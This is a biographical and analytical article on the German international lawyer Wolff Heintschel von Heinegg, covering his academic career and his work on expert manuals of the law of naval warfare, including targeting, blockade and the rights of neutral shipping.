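# Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg: career and work on the law of naval warfare

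## Legal training and university career in Germany

Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg (born 1957) is a German professor of international law who specializes in the law of naval warfare, which governs fighting, the capture of ships and cargo, and relations between warring and neutral states at sea. He trained at the Ruhr-Universität Bochum, held a professorship in Augsburg, and then taught for more than two decades at the Europa-Universität Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), where he is now emeritus. He held the Stockton Chair at the US Naval War College for two academic years.

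### The law of naval warfare

Much of the law of naval warfare belongs to international humanitarian law, which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, regardless of who started it. Some of its rules resemble those for war on land. A warship may attack only a military objective, meaning an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage. Other rules have no close equivalent on land, because navies have long attacked trade as well as each other. A belligerent (a state that is party to the conflict) may stop an enemy merchant ship and capture it and any enemy cargo, even if the ship has no military use. A court of the capturing state then decides whether the capture was lawful. Lawyers call these rules prize law. A belligerent may also declare a blockade, which closes an enemy coast or port to the ships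 of all states, provided it enforces the closure.

Both practices hurt states that have no part in the war. Such states are legally neutral. A neutral government must not supply warships to either side or let them use its ports as a base. In return, it can demand that the belligerents keep their fighting out of its coastal waters and, within limits, leave its merchant ships free to trade. These limits cause most of the trouble, because a belligerent will want to search neutral ships for arms bound for the enemy.

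Governments agreed on most of the treaties on naval warfare at the Second Hague Peace Conference of 1907. Eight of its thirteen conventions dealt with war at sea, including those on mines, the bombardment of coasts by warships, and the rights and duties of neutral powers. Two years later, a conference in London drew up a declaration on blockade and the seizure of neutral cargo, but no state ratified it. In both world wars, the belligerents declared large stretches of sea to be war zones, where submarines sank merchant ships without warning. Later treaty-makers mostly avoided the subject. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 protects the wounded, the shipwrecked and hospital ships, and the First Additional Protocol of 1977 largely does not cover combat between ships. Determining the present law therefore requires working out which of the 1907 rules still apply and which unwritten rules have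 developed alongside them.

For a long time, few people in West Germany took an interest in the law of naval warfare. In the foreword to *Seekriegsrecht und Neutralität im Seekrieg* ("The Law of Naval Warfare and Neutrality in Naval War"), Heintschel von Heinegg (1995) conceded that the field looks marginal at first sight, a matter for the United States as the one remaining great sea power. He also thought it right that, until the end of the 1980s, a country in West Germany's position had put other parts of the law of armed conflict first. In his account, the war between Iran and Iraq from 1980 to 1988 changed the field's importance. Both countries attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, including tankers under neutral flags, and Iran laid mines there. He argued that a country that lives by exports needs open sea routes and cannot be indifferent to the law that governs them in wartime,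 especially when most of the treaties date from 1907. This argument would apply even to a country with hardly any navy.

### From student to professor in Bochum

German lawyers study law, sit a first state examination, spend about two years as trainees in courts and public offices, and then sit a second state examination. Those who want to become professors also write a doctoral thesis, often while working as an assistant at a professor's chair. They then complete the habilitation, the qualification for a professorship, which usually requires a second major thesis. After that they can be offered a chair, usually at a different university. The international lawyer Heike Krieger, for example, began her studies in 1987, passed the first examination in 1993, finished both the second examination and the doctorate in 1998, and completed the habilitation in 2004, according to a CV from Freie Universität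 Berlin (2024).

Heintschel von Heinegg completed his doctorate in 1988 and his habilitation in 1994, both in Bochum. His earlier training is harder to date. A CV from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War starts with his professorships, and neither it nor the forewords to his two theses mention a first degree or either state examination.

Knut Ipsen was the decisive person in these years. He was professor of international law at Bochum, rector of the university by 1989 and later president of the German Red Cross. Heintschel von Heinegg calls Ipsen his teacher and says that Ipsen won him over to international law when he was still a student. Heintschel von Heinegg then worked as an assistant at Ipsen's chair and at the university's Institut für Friedenssicherungsrecht und Humanitäres Völkerrecht (institute for the law on keeping the peace and humanitarian law).

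His doctoral thesis, though, was about the peacetime law of the sea. In *Der Ägäis-Konflikt* ("The Aegean Conflict"), Heintschel von Heinegg (1989) examined the dispute over the continental shelf, one of six he counted between Greece and Turkey. The shelf is the seabed off a coast, where the coastal state alone may extract oil, gas and minerals. In the autumn of 1973 oil was found near the Greek island of Thasos, and the Greek industry ministry expected 50,000 barrels a day from 1977 and 180,000 in the 1980s. The two governments made incompatible claims to the seabed. Greece held that an island has its own continental shelf, just as a mainland coast does, and Turkey denied it. Greek islands are scattered over the whole Aegean, so the Greek view, if correct, would shut Turkey out of most of the shelf.

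No treaty could settle the matter, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. Turkey had ratified none of the four Geneva conventions of 1958 on the law of the sea, and on 30 April 1982 it voted against the new United Nations convention, which was adopted by 130 votes to 4. The matter therefore had to be settled under customary law, which binds states without their signature. Customary law consists of a general practice among states and *opinio iuris*, the conviction that the law requires the practice. In Bern in November 1976, the two governments had already agreed to study the practice of other states and to look there for principles and practical criteria.

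Before examining state practice, Heintschel von Heinegg spends about forty pages on method, mostly on what may count as practice and how to prove the legal conviction behind it (*opinio iuris*). He asks whether a national statute qualifies, or a government's abstract statement of legal opinion, or a treaty between two neighbours. Each is difficult, because a statute may only assert a claim, a delegate at a conference may be bargaining, and two neighbours may have agreed on a maritime boundary in exchange for something on land. He then goes through national legislation and boundary agreements, looks separately for *opinio iuris*, and finally turns to other scholars' work. An annex covers the statutes and agreements.

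He separates the question of whether an island has a continental shelf from the question of how much weight it carries when two states draw a boundary between their shelves. To answer the second, he sorts boundary agreements by whether they give islands full weight, partial weight or none. He adds seven court rulings, arbitral awards and conciliation proposals, from the North Sea cases of 1969 to the dispute between Libya and Malta in 1985. In the arbitration between Britain and France, for example, the tribunal gave the Scilly Isles half the effect they would have had as ordinary coast. From this material he draws size, position, population and habitability as possible criteria, and he tests each against the basic idea of the continental shelf. The last part of the book applies the law to the northern Aegean, the Cyclades and the Dodecanese in turn to determine how much each group of islands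 affects the boundary.

Ipsen wrote the preface to the published thesis. In his view, secondary literature was not enough, and the project also required work with documents and on-site inquiries. He writes that several months at the United Nations in New York, many conferences on the law of the sea, and a command of modern Greek made this possible. He also calls the book the first comprehensive study in any language of the continental shelf of islands against the background of the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, and reports that the Bochum faculty gave it the highest praise. As Heintschel von Heinegg's teacher, Ipsen was bound to be generous. The months in New York are relevant because a good part of the book follows what delegates said at that conference and in the committee that prepared it.

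Heintschel von Heinegg soon turned to naval warfare. In 1989, the year his dissertation appeared in print, he and Horst Fischer published a select bibliography on the law of naval warfare in the Bochum institute's series, according to his list of publications (*Schriftenverzeichnis*). His habilitation thesis followed from this work. Bochum's law faculty accepted it in the spring of 1994 on the reports of three referees: Ipsen, the constitutional lawyer Hans D. Jarass and the diplomat Tono Eitel. The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, Germany's main public funder of research, had supported him with a habilitation grant, and the Foreign Office paid part of the printing costs. Like the dissertation, the book addresses early on how to prove unwritten rules. The dissertation's field lacked treaties, whereas those on naval warfare exist but are old. The book's argument about present-day naval war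 belongs with his later writing on targets, blockade and neutral ships.

### Augsburg and Frankfurt (Oder)

Heintschel von Heinegg already appears as "Prof. Dr." on the title page of the 1995 book, but with no university named. His first known professorship was in public international law at Augsburg, though the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War gives no dates for it. He lists an article on international environmental law in the University of Augsburg's yearbook for 1996/97, so he was probably there by then.

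No source gives the year of his move to the Viadrina either, but it must have been 2001 at the latest. The German science news service idw reported his election as vice-dean of the Viadrina's law faculty at the age of 43, when he already held a chair there. The library catalogue VIAF, under *Heintschel von Heinegg, Wolff*, lists his year of birth as 1957, so the election must have taken place in 2000 or 2001.

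The Viadrina is a small university on the Polish border, with about 4,000 students and a focus on law, business and cultural studies. At the end of 2024 its law faculty had 23 professorships. His chair covered public law, in particular public international law, European law and foreign constitutional law. In German usage public law includes constitutional and administrative law as well as the law between states, so the holder of such a chair teaches far more than the law of war. European University Viadrina's *Forschungsprofil* lists research fields from humanitarian law and the law of the sea to European security law and media law.

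He was dean of the law faculty from October 2004 to October 2008, then vice-president of the university until November 2012. The International Society for Military Law and the Law of War also lists visiting professorships in Kaliningrad, Almaty, Santiago de Cuba, Nice and Canberra, again without dates.

The end of his tenure is also uncertain. European University Viadrina has published the succession without a retirement date, but the handover probably fell in late 2024 or the first half of 2025. *Professorships at the Faculty of Law*, a university staff list from around the winter of 2024/25, still lists him as holder of the chair. The university's annual report, *Viadrina 2024*, records that Markus Beham accepted the professorship of public law and international law for the summer semester of 2025. *Personen*, the chair's own staff page, lists Beham as the holder and Heintschel von Heinegg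 as emeritus. Beham plans to research the human rights obligations of companies and sustainability law, but two of the three doctoral theses in progress at the chair are on the surveillance of undersea infrastructure and on hybrid warfare.

### The textbook and the commentary

Much of what Heintschel von Heinegg has written for other lawyers does not concern ships. His longest-running commitment is to "Völkerrecht" ("International Law"), the textbook that Ipsen edited and that German lawyers know by Ipsen's name. He joined it with the third edition in 1990, two years after his doctorate, and wrote three chapters, totalling almost two hundred pages, on treaties, the other sources of international law, and environmental law. The chapter on other sources deals with what counts as custom, a question on which much of his Aegean thesis had depended. By the sixth edition in 2014 he was also writing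 on the law of the sea and the use of force. He and Volker Epping took over as editors with the 2018 edition, for which Heintschel von Heinegg also wrote the chapter on the law of armed conflict. They published the eighth edition in 2024.

Heintschel von Heinegg has edited a commentary on European Union law with Christoph Vedder. It explains the treaties article by article for practitioners. He dates the first version to 2007. That version covered the treaty for a European constitution, which French and Dutch voters had rejected in 2005. The 2011 edition covered the treaties in force, and the editors revised it in 2018. His many contributions to the 2018 edition included the sections on Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, the procedure against a member state that breaches the Union's basic values, and Article 50, under which Britain was then leaving. For a separate commentary, the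 "Frankfurter Kommentar" of 2017, he wrote well over 200 pages on the Union's foreign and security policy.

The list also includes some more unusual items. "Keine Angst vor Art. 14 GG!" ("Don't Be Afraid of Article 14!"), a two-part article for law students written with Ulrich Haltern in 1993, deals with the constitutional guarantee of property. There is also a 1999 handbook on the law of energy plants and a 2003 study, written with Michael Heghmanns, of how the East German secret police monitored the reporting of the regional newspaper *Lausitzer Rundschau*.

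## The Naval War College, military-law societies and expert manuals

### The Stockton Chair

Heintschel von Heinegg twice left Frankfurt (Oder) to spend an academic year at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where the navy educates its officers. The college set up a chair of international law on 11 July 1951, and in October 1967 the Secretary of the Navy named it after Rear Admiral Charles H. Stockton (1845–1924), president of the college from 1898 to 1900. Stockton wrote the navy's first code of the law of naval warfare, published in 1900, and was later the first American delegate to the London conference that produced the unratified declaration on blockade and neutral cargo.

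The holder of the chair teaches, does research and reviews the curriculum. The subjects range from the United Nations Charter and arms control to naval warfare and neutrality. The post normally lasts one academic year and is open to foreigners. The college wants its officers to understand the law that affects their operations, and it expects the visiting scholars to learn more about how armed forces apply it. The first holder was Manley O. Hudson, a Harvard professor and former judge of the Permanent Court of International Justice. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen followed in 1953, and Leo Gross and Howard Levie held the chair later. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who worked on several of the same manuals as Heintschel von Heinegg, held it in 1999 and 2002. Stockton Distinguished Scholar in Residence, the title the University of Reading announced for its professor Michael Schmitt, is a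 different post.

Heintschel von Heinegg held the chair in 2003/2004, before he became dean in Frankfurt (Oder), and again in 2012/2013, starting shortly before he stepped down as vice-president there. Neither his CVs nor the college's description of the chair mentions the courses he taught, so his publications are the best guide to his work at the college.

Heintschel von Heinegg's publications point to a connection with the college that began well before 2003 and outlasted both his terms there. In 1990 he reported for a German journal on a Newport conference about enemy merchant ships. His *List of Publications* lists thirteen papers in volumes that the college published between 1998 and 2018, starting with one on straits. Several from around his first term deal with stopping ships at sea after the attacks of 11 September 2001, either in the American-led Operation Enduring Freedom or to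 keep weapons of mass destruction from spreading. A long paper on sovereignty and neutrality in cyberspace appeared in *International Law Studies* in 2013, during or just after his second term. According to the U.S. Naval War College's *Stockton Center for International Law*, the college has published the journal since 1895, and it is the oldest international law periodical in the United States.

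### Offices in societies and institutes

His longest-held office is in the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War. The society is a professional association founded in 1956, with about 900 members, many of them military and civilian legal advisers, judges or prosecutors, according to the University of Exeter's *Exeter Law School academics join board of directors of professional association*. It holds congresses and a seminar for legal advisers, and has committees on humanitarian law, military criminal law, maritime and air operations, defence procurement and the history of the subject. Before he held office, he and Cecilie Hellestveit wrote the general report for its 2009 congress in Tunisia, some 200 pages on practice and customary law in military operations. He became vice-president in May 2012 and president in May 2018, according to the society.

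It is unclear whether he is still president. The society's undated page *Office holders* lists him as president and Darren Stewart, a retired brigadier, as senior vice-president. Stewart still had that title in September 2025, according to the society's *Presentations of Speakers* for a conference in Bruges. Heintschel von Heinegg was plausibly still president then too, but Stewart may have kept his post under someone else. No successor is on record. Heintschel von Heinegg has also been vice-president of the German Society of Military Law and the Law of War, but his CV gives no dates for this.

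From 2007 to 2016 he sat on the council of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in San Remo, Italy. The council oversees the institute's management and sets its programme, according to the institute's *Election of the new President of the Institute*. The institute trains officers and officials, and every September it holds a round table on current questions of humanitarian law. He and Gian Luca Beruto edited the papers of the 2011 round table, which was on new weapon technologies. The institute is also closely associated with the San Remo Manual, the best known of the texts he helped to write.

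Heintschel von Heinegg was also rapporteur of the maritime neutrality committee of the International Law Association, a private body whose committees study areas of law and report to its conferences. He reported on the committee's work at Cairo in 1992 and Buenos Aires in 1994, years when the San Remo experts were also meeting. In May 2013 he became a senior fellow of the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn, a NATO-accredited research and training centre. He also joined the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC), a panel that proposed norms for the conduct of states and companies online. He left after one year for personal reasons, according to the GCSC's *Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg*.

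### How the experts made the San Remo Manual

An expert manual restates existing law in numbered rules. Its authors write in a personal capacity, so it does not commit their governments. In a national manual, a government tells its own forces what the law requires. Heintschel von Heinegg has written both kinds. He contributed the text on armed conflict at sea to the German defence ministry's 1992 handbook, and in 2002 he and a naval captain named Unbehau published the German Navy's handbook for commanders.

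Work on the San Remo Manual took six years, from 1988 to 1994. The institute in San Remo convened the group of lawyers and naval experts, with support from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), as the ICRC's *The humanity compass* (2025) recalls. The experts divided the subject up and took one part of it at a time, in meetings of four or five days:

- Bochum, November 1989: which ships and other objects are military objectives, and how to distinguish them from the rest.
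- Toulon, October 1990: methods and means of combat.
- Bergen, September 1991: the stopping, searching, diverting and capturing of ships, and the effect of the United Nations Charter on the law of naval warfare.
- Ottawa, September 1992: the sea areas in which belligerents may operate.

Heintschel von Heinegg edited the volumes on all four. Judging by their contents, a rapporteur wrote a report on the state of the law, other participants answered with written commentaries, and the group discussed both. After Bochum he also wrote a 29-page summary of the discussion. For Bergen he was a rapporteur, and his introductory report on when a belligerent may visit and capture ships takes up 91 pages of *Visit, search, diversion, and capture* (1995), which has 210 pages according to its library record.

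A drafting committee that included Heintschel von Heinegg then turned this material into black-letter rules, which are short numbered statements without reasons. The reasons went into a separate Explanation, for which he wrote the 35 pages on measures short of attack (visit, search, diversion and capture). The group adopted the manual in 1994. Cambridge University Press published it with the Explanation in 1995, edited by Louise Doswald-Beck.

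Heintschel von Heinegg prepared the discussion on capture, edited the record of it, helped draft the rules and explained them to readers. This overlap was probably hard to avoid with so few specialists in the field, but it means he influenced the manual's treatment of capture more than readers would guess from a text adopted by a group.

### The air-warfare and Tallinn manuals

Other groups copied the San Remo format for areas of law that also had few treaties, including air warfare, which has even fewer of its own than naval warfare. Heintschel von Heinegg sat on the drafting committee of the Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare, which his publication list dates to 2009. The Belgian group of the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War scheduled a conference for 4 December 2025 on whether the manual needs changing, according to the society's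 events page.

Michael Schmitt edited the first Tallinn Manual, on cyber warfare, which came out in 2013. Heintschel von Heinegg was again on the drafting committee, and the European University Viadrina lists the book among his chair's publications. The second Tallinn Manual covers cyber operations more generally. His CV dates it to 2016 and lists him in the group of experts, but his publication list doesn't mention a drafting role. He also helped draft the Oslo Manual of 2020, on select topics of the law of armed conflict, which Dinstein edited with the Norwegian Arne Willy Dahl.

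He has also written for the ICRC's new commentaries on the Geneva Conventions, covering twelve articles of the Second Convention, most of them on hospital ships and other protected craft, and eleven articles of the Third, on the money of prisoners of war. This work is narrower than writing a manual, because a commentator interprets words that states have agreed on, while the writer of a manual must often decide first whether a rule exists.

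### Whether manuals record the law or shape it

An expert manual has little formal legal standing. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, judges apply treaties, custom and general principles of law, and use scholars' writings only as an aid to finding the rules. A manual counts as such a writing, however many people worked on it. The introductory note *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2010) describes the manual in modest terms, as a contemporary restatement in which most provisions state existing law and a few might be considered progressive developments.

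In practice the manual has had far more influence than that. The institute credits it with inspiring national military manuals throughout the world, which casts doubt on the description of it as a mere record. Lawyers use national manuals to prove custom, because a manual is good evidence of what a state believes the law requires and some evidence of what it does. If the experts write down a rule that few states follow, and several navies then copy it into their manuals, a researcher ten years later may find it in all of them and reasonably conclude that it is custom. The rule may have become custom by then, but only because the experts wrote it down.

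Germany is a small example. Heintschel von Heinegg's text for the 1992 handbook appeared in the middle of the San Remo round tables, and his handbook for naval commanders came after the manual. This matters even if nobody acted improperly, because when the German handbooks and the San Remo Manual agree on a point, they are not independent evidence for it.

The University of Adelaide's *Update to the San Remo Manual*, from a research team that works on the revision, finds that the manual left some uncertainties unresolved and that its wording was at times unclear or self-contradictory. A legal adviser who relies on a rule with these flaws may not know that it is a compromise.

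Despite these objections, expert manuals are better than waiting for a new treaty. Governments have not negotiated a general treaty on naval warfare since 1907, and commanders at sea need guidance in the meantime. States can also reject a rule they dislike, in their own manuals or in public statements. This defence is strongest for large navies with their own lawyers, because a small navy without any will find it easier to adopt the manual as it stands.

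Heintschel von Heinegg published a chapter on the manual's history and methodology in 2019, but his sharpest assessment of it came in spring 2024, in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, a tribute he wrote after Dinstein's death. He accepts that the manual is widely regarded as reflecting customary law, but finds that state practice and *opinio iuris* do not support parts of it. Some faults are plain mistakes, such as a category of "auxiliary aircraft" that in his view does not exist. Others are more serious. He thinks the special protection for ships that fight pollution was new in 1994 and is not customary law. He calls the section on self-defence probably the most confusing in the manual, and attributes this to the British government's position in the 1980s.

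So he takes the strict view that a manual should record the law, and by that standard he faults a text he helped to draft, though the post does not mention his part in it. The criticism is more useful because it comes from a contributor who does not object to expert manuals in general and later wrote another one.

The strict view is harder to apply in his later work on new technologies, where there is little practice to record. The first Tallinn Manual had no long series of cyber wars to draw on, so it had to determine how far rules made for bombs and ships applied to cyber warfare. The experts revising the San Remo Manual faced the same problem with unmanned vessels and disagreed among themselves. Experts who answer such questions do more than record the law, even if every step of their reasoning starts from existing law.

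### The revision of the San Remo Manual

Heintschel von Heinegg called for a revision early, publishing an article in 2006 on how to update the manual. A small group of experts started the project in 2019 with the consent of the San Remo institute's council, which he had left by then. The Naval War College hosted an early exploratory conference, according to Maritime Review's *International Law of Naval Warfare Is Set for an Update*. The pandemic and a shortage of money then slowed the work.

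He was initially a member of the group but had left by the spring of 2024. In the tribute to Dinstein, he writes that some members withdrew because they were unhappy with the slow pace and the tight limits on changing the black-letter rules. They wrote their own manual, the Newport Manual of 2023, and he is one of its four authors. If the San Remo Manual only recorded the law, one would expect those revising it to change a rule as soon as the law had changed or the rule had proved mistaken. Their reluctance to change the black-letter rules suggests that the text had acquired an authority of its own. According to the Lieber Institute post, the Newport Manual has no black-letter rules that its drafters can amend only by unanimous consent, and its editors planned to discuss amendments regularly with outsiders.

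The San Remo project restarted in December 2024, when the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual Project Statement* announced a drafting committee under Laurent Gisel of the ICRC, with the Norwegian Red Cross helping to raise money. Fausto Pocar remained chairman of the steering committee, on which Dahl also sits. The institute promised to review the expert group's membership for a better balance of gender and geography, and to consult states during the work and at the end. Both promises address objections that critics might raise to the older way of making manuals.

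The reorganised group first met in San Remo in September 2025, with 52 participants: five from the steering committee, seven from the drafting committee and 40 experts, according to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Newsletter N. 104* (2025). Observers also take part, including the International Maritime Rescue Federation, which reports that it hopes for clearer protection of search and rescue. The newsletter does not name the 40 experts, so Heintschel von Heinegg may have returned, but nothing indicates that he has.

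Governments seem to be more involved in the work this time. In *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2026), a May report to the United Nations, the British government writes that a Royal Navy lawyer "represented the United Kingdom" in the group of experts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the experts speak only for themselves. Britain is also revising its own manual of the law of armed conflict with the help of academic lawyers, so the two texts may again influence each other. At the September meeting, the experts worked through a first set of the existing rules. The United Kingdom expected the next meeting to take place in Singapore later in 2026, and the institute aims to finish the whole revision, including the commentary, in 2027.

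## His writing on targets, blockade and neutral ships

### The habilitation thesis

In *Seekriegsrecht und Neutralität im Seekrieg*, Heintschel von Heinegg examines which rules of naval warfare still apply under the United Nations Charter. The Charter forbids states from using force against each other, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Before this ban, a state could lawfully go to war, and both sides then gained the right to stop and search neutral ships. Today at least one side has normally broken the Charter by going to war, and it is not obvious why that side should keep any rights against a neutral ship on the high seas.

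When he wrote the book, some lawyers doubted that the subject was worth studying. The Cold War had ended, the Security Council had acted together against Iraq, and a German textbook of 1991 said that the world no longer accepted war as an instrument of politics. Heintschel von Heinegg replied in his introduction that such arguments went back to the League of Nations and had convinced only people who already denied the need for a law of war. He thought the unity over Iraq was a one-off, because Russia needed Western help for its economy, the industrial countries needed oil from the Gulf, and China wanted to end its isolation after the events on Tiananmen Square. He also expected new disputes over the resources of the sea, as coastal states claimed wider zones and poorer countries built up navies to protect them. He was right that naval war would return, though the recent wars in the Black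 Sea and the Gulf had other causes.

He characterizes the law of war as a *Notordnung*, an emergency order. In the introduction, he argues that collective security will only partly succeed in preventing and limiting conflicts, and that this is partly why international law also has rules that restrain force once fighting has begun. On this view, the law of blockade and capture applies because the ban on war has failed, and it does not license anyone to start a war.

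The obvious objection is that an aggressor then gains rights from its own wrong. The usual reply is that each side calls the other the aggressor, so if only the victim had rights, neither would feel bound by the rules. The San Remo Manual applies the same rules to all parties even when the Security Council has authorized one side to use force, but no member state may cite neutrality to justify ignoring the Council's decisions. Heintschel von Heinegg has also defended neutrality against lawyers who think the Charter has made it obsolete. The title of his 2004 essay translates as "Against the Tale of the Death of the Law of Neutrality", and in 2007 he called its supposed irrelevance a myth.

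To prove unwritten rules, the book examines what states did in each war. For exclusion zones, it covers conflicts from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 to the Falklands War and the Iran–Iraq War. For the capture of enemy ships since 1945, it examines military manuals as well as wartime conduct. The world wars are difficult evidence for this method. Submarines sank merchant ships without warning for years, which looks like a general practice, but governments often defended the sinkings as reprisals and so conceded that they would otherwise be illegal.

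### The Newport Manual

Almost thirty years later, he covered the same subjects with others in *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2023). The Naval War College's page credits nine authors, including James Kraska and Raul Pedrozo, from Australia, Germany, India, Japan, Britain and the United States. In his own list of publications, Heintschel von Heinegg names only the four who edited the second edition: himself, Kraska, David Letts and Pedrozo.

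His dissatisfaction with the San Remo revision was one reason for the new manual. Kraska, who heads the college's centre for international law, gave other reasons in Just Security in June 2023. He expected the United States and its allies to fight any major naval war as a coalition, and each national manual gives only one government's view. He also considered the San Remo Manual outdated and thought it too often turned peacetime law into rules for war. He cites rule 34, which requires belligerents to have "due regard" for a neutral coastal state's economic rights, such as fishing, when they fight in its waters beyond the territorial sea. Kraska holds that this duty applies only in peacetime, and adds that some national manuals contain similar errors.

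Mantı (2025), in *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, likewise traces the project to both outdated technology and a dispute over whether some San Remo rules stated existing law or added humanitarian aims to it. In the review article *The Newport Manual*, Fink (2025) calls the San Remo Manual authoritative but partly outdated and finds important differences between the two manuals, including on attacks on passenger craft. Fink knows the subject well but is not a complete outsider, since he wrote a chapter with Heintschel von Heinegg in 2020.

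The Newport Manual claims to state the law as it is, and describes where the large navies agree and differ. Kraska concedes that if the manual has a bias, it is towards the practice of major maritime powers. That is a serious limitation, because states that protest when a foreign warship stops their merchant ships also help to make customary law, and the manual's authors all come from the United States or countries that Kraska counts among its allies and partners. Kraska also explains that the manual relies on only a few scholars, "titanic figures" among whom he includes Heintschel von Heinegg. Heintschel von Heinegg helped to write the manual, so it rests partly on his own earlier reading of the law.

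By June 2025, readers had downloaded the Newport Manual more than 11,800 times, and naval colleges had translated it into Japanese and Korean, according to Kraska's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (Lieber Institute, 2025). The four editors published the second edition in 2025, after a workshop with about forty participants in Newport in May 2024. Letts reports in *David Letts on the "Updated Newport Manual"* (Lawfire, 2025) that the new edition contains no major changes of doctrine and that the editors will revise it again only if the law or practice changes significantly.

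In one new footnote, the editors return to the question of the 1995 thesis and stress that Russia and Ukraine have equal rights and duties under the law of war. They also cite an incident off Bulgaria, where the Russian corvette *Vasily Bykov* stopped and searched the *Şükrü Okan*, a Turkish-owned freighter under the flag of Palau. They use it as evidence that a belligerent may operate in a neutral state's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea in which a coastal state controls fishing and seabed resources. They thus rely on the practice of a state widely condemned as the aggressor to support a right against neutral ships.

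### Attacks on merchant ships

Merchant ships are normally civilian objects, so a belligerent should capture enemy ones rather than sink them. Under the 1936 London Protocol, a warship may sink a merchant ship only after bringing the passengers, crew and ship's papers to safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search.

The San Remo experts combined this tradition with the definition of a military objective from the First Additional Protocol. Under the San Remo Manual, an enemy merchant ship becomes a lawful target if, for example, it lays mines, carries troops, passes on military intelligence or sails in a convoy guarded by enemy warships. A neutral ship loses its protection on similar grounds. A warship may also attack a neutral ship whose crew clearly refuse to stop after a warning, if there is good reason to think the ship is breaching a blockade or carrying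 contraband (goods for the enemy that are useful in war).

The difficult case is a tanker carrying oil for export. The oil does not help the enemy's forces fight, but the money from its sale may pay for their weapons. The United States regards objects that sustain the war effort in this way as possible targets, while many other states require a closer link to the fighting. In Just Security, Kraska cites this as an example of reasonable disagreement between states. The second edition illustrates the debate with Russian attacks on Ukrainian cargo terminals and grain warehouses, and with Ukraine's warning that all vessels bound for Russian ports were at risk.

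The editors are less cautious about pipelines. According to the Lieber Institute post, they conclude that if Ukraine was behind the explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, the pipelines were lawful targets because they helped to sustain Russia's war effort. This is the joint view of four editors, so it may not match what Heintschel von Heinegg would have written alone.

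The conclusion is hard to defend even under the American theory. Nord Stream 1 had stopped delivering gas weeks before the explosions, and Nord Stream 2 had never begun commercial operation, so neither was earning Russia money from gas. If the chance that Russia might reopen them and earn money later were enough to make them targets, almost any idle export facility would be one. Companies from countries outside the war also owned shares in Nord Stream 1, and the San Remo Manual requires belligerents to take care not to damage pipelines that do not serve the belligerents alone.

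According to Lawfire, the second edition also distinguishes proportionality at sea from proportionality on land, on the ground that naval forces aim mainly at platforms rather than individuals. How far a commander applies this distinction matters greatly, because a merchant ship that has become a target still has civilian sailors on board.

### Blockade

Early blockades were little more than sieges from the sea. The first naval blockade was probably the one the Dutch declared in 1584 against Flemish ports under Spanish control, which allowed them to seize neutral ships whatever the cargo. To capture a neutral ship under a blockade, a belligerent still only has to show that the ship was trying to reach or leave the closed coast. Without a blockade, it may capture neutral cargo only if the cargo is contraband, and ordinary food for civilians usually is not.

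Heintschel von Heinegg published at least six pieces on blockade between 2000 and 2015, including an encyclopedia entry that Opinio Juris' *A Blockade by the Book* (2026) recommends as the most accessible account. He considers the 21 articles on blockade in the unratified London Declaration of 1909 the last authoritative statement of the subject. In an invented case that illustrates these rules and the later ones in the San Remo Manual, a coastal state has closed its enemy's main port, and a neutral ship approaches with 30,000 tonnes of wheat that a trader has sold to a mill there.

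The blockading state must declare the blockade and announce when it begins, how long it will last, which stretch of coast it covers and how long neutral ships already in port have to leave. The United States military command for the Middle East announced the blockade of Iranian ports in a press release on 12 April 2026, and the blockade began at 10 a.m. Eastern time the next day. The press release was enough, according to Opinio Juris.

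Neutral governments must also receive notice. If the grain ship left its home port after its government received the notice, the captain is presumed to know of the blockade. If the captain could not have known, an officer from the blockading fleet must warn the ship directly and record the warning in its logbook. The ship can then turn away without penalty.

The blockade must also be effective, meaning that the force maintaining it is strong enough to prevent access to the coast. A storm that drives the warships away for two days does not end the blockade. But if the navy has only one patrol boat on station and most ships sail past it, the blockade is not effective, and the state has no right to capture the grain ship for breaching it.

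The navy must treat ships of all flags alike. If it regularly lets an ally's freighters through, the owners of the grain ship can challenge its capture in the prize court. A blockade also may not bar access to neutral ports, so the American declaration needed an exception for ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz to ports outside Iran.

Suppose the blockade meets all these conditions and the captain sails on despite the warning. The navy may capture the ship, but it may attack only if the crew clearly resist capture after a further warning. A prize court decides what happens to the vessel and the wheat, and it makes no difference that the wheat was for civilians.

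If people in the port are going hungry, whether the navy must let the wheat through depends on which manual it follows. Under the San Remo Manual, the blockading state must let food through when civilians do not have enough. It may search the shipment, set the route and insist that a neutral state or an impartial humanitarian organization supervise the distribution. The second edition of the Newport Manual finds no evidence of such a duty in customary law. At most, it says, the blockading state may not arbitrarily refuse a request from a qualified humanitarian organization. That rule would not cover the trader's wheat, because no such organization has asked to deliver it.

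Harm to civilians can also make the whole blockade unlawful. The San Remo Manual prohibits a blockade if its sole purpose is to starve civilians or deny them other essential goods, or if it harms them excessively in relation to the expected military advantage. The first ban is easy to evade, because almost any government can name some military purpose. Heintschel von Heinegg sees the same weakness in a 1907 convention that forbids states to lay contact mines off an enemy coast with the sole aim of stopping commercial shipping. He thinks it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to prove that a minefield had no other purpose. The same reasoning applies to starvation, so the protection of civilians depends mainly on the ban on excessive harm.

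Critics want stronger protection for civilians. Drew (2012), in *An Analysis of the Legality of Maritime Blockade*, points out that blockade, which is meant to cripple an economy, can devastate civilians as well as the armed forces. Frostad (2018), in *Naval Blockade*, finds the San Remo rules on the subject unsatisfactory. *Encirclement, Deprivation, and Humanity*, a proposal for revising those rules, starts from the return of mass starvation in war. It also notes that some lawyers doubt whether the ban on starving civilians covers naval encirclement, a doubt not found in the San Remo Manual.

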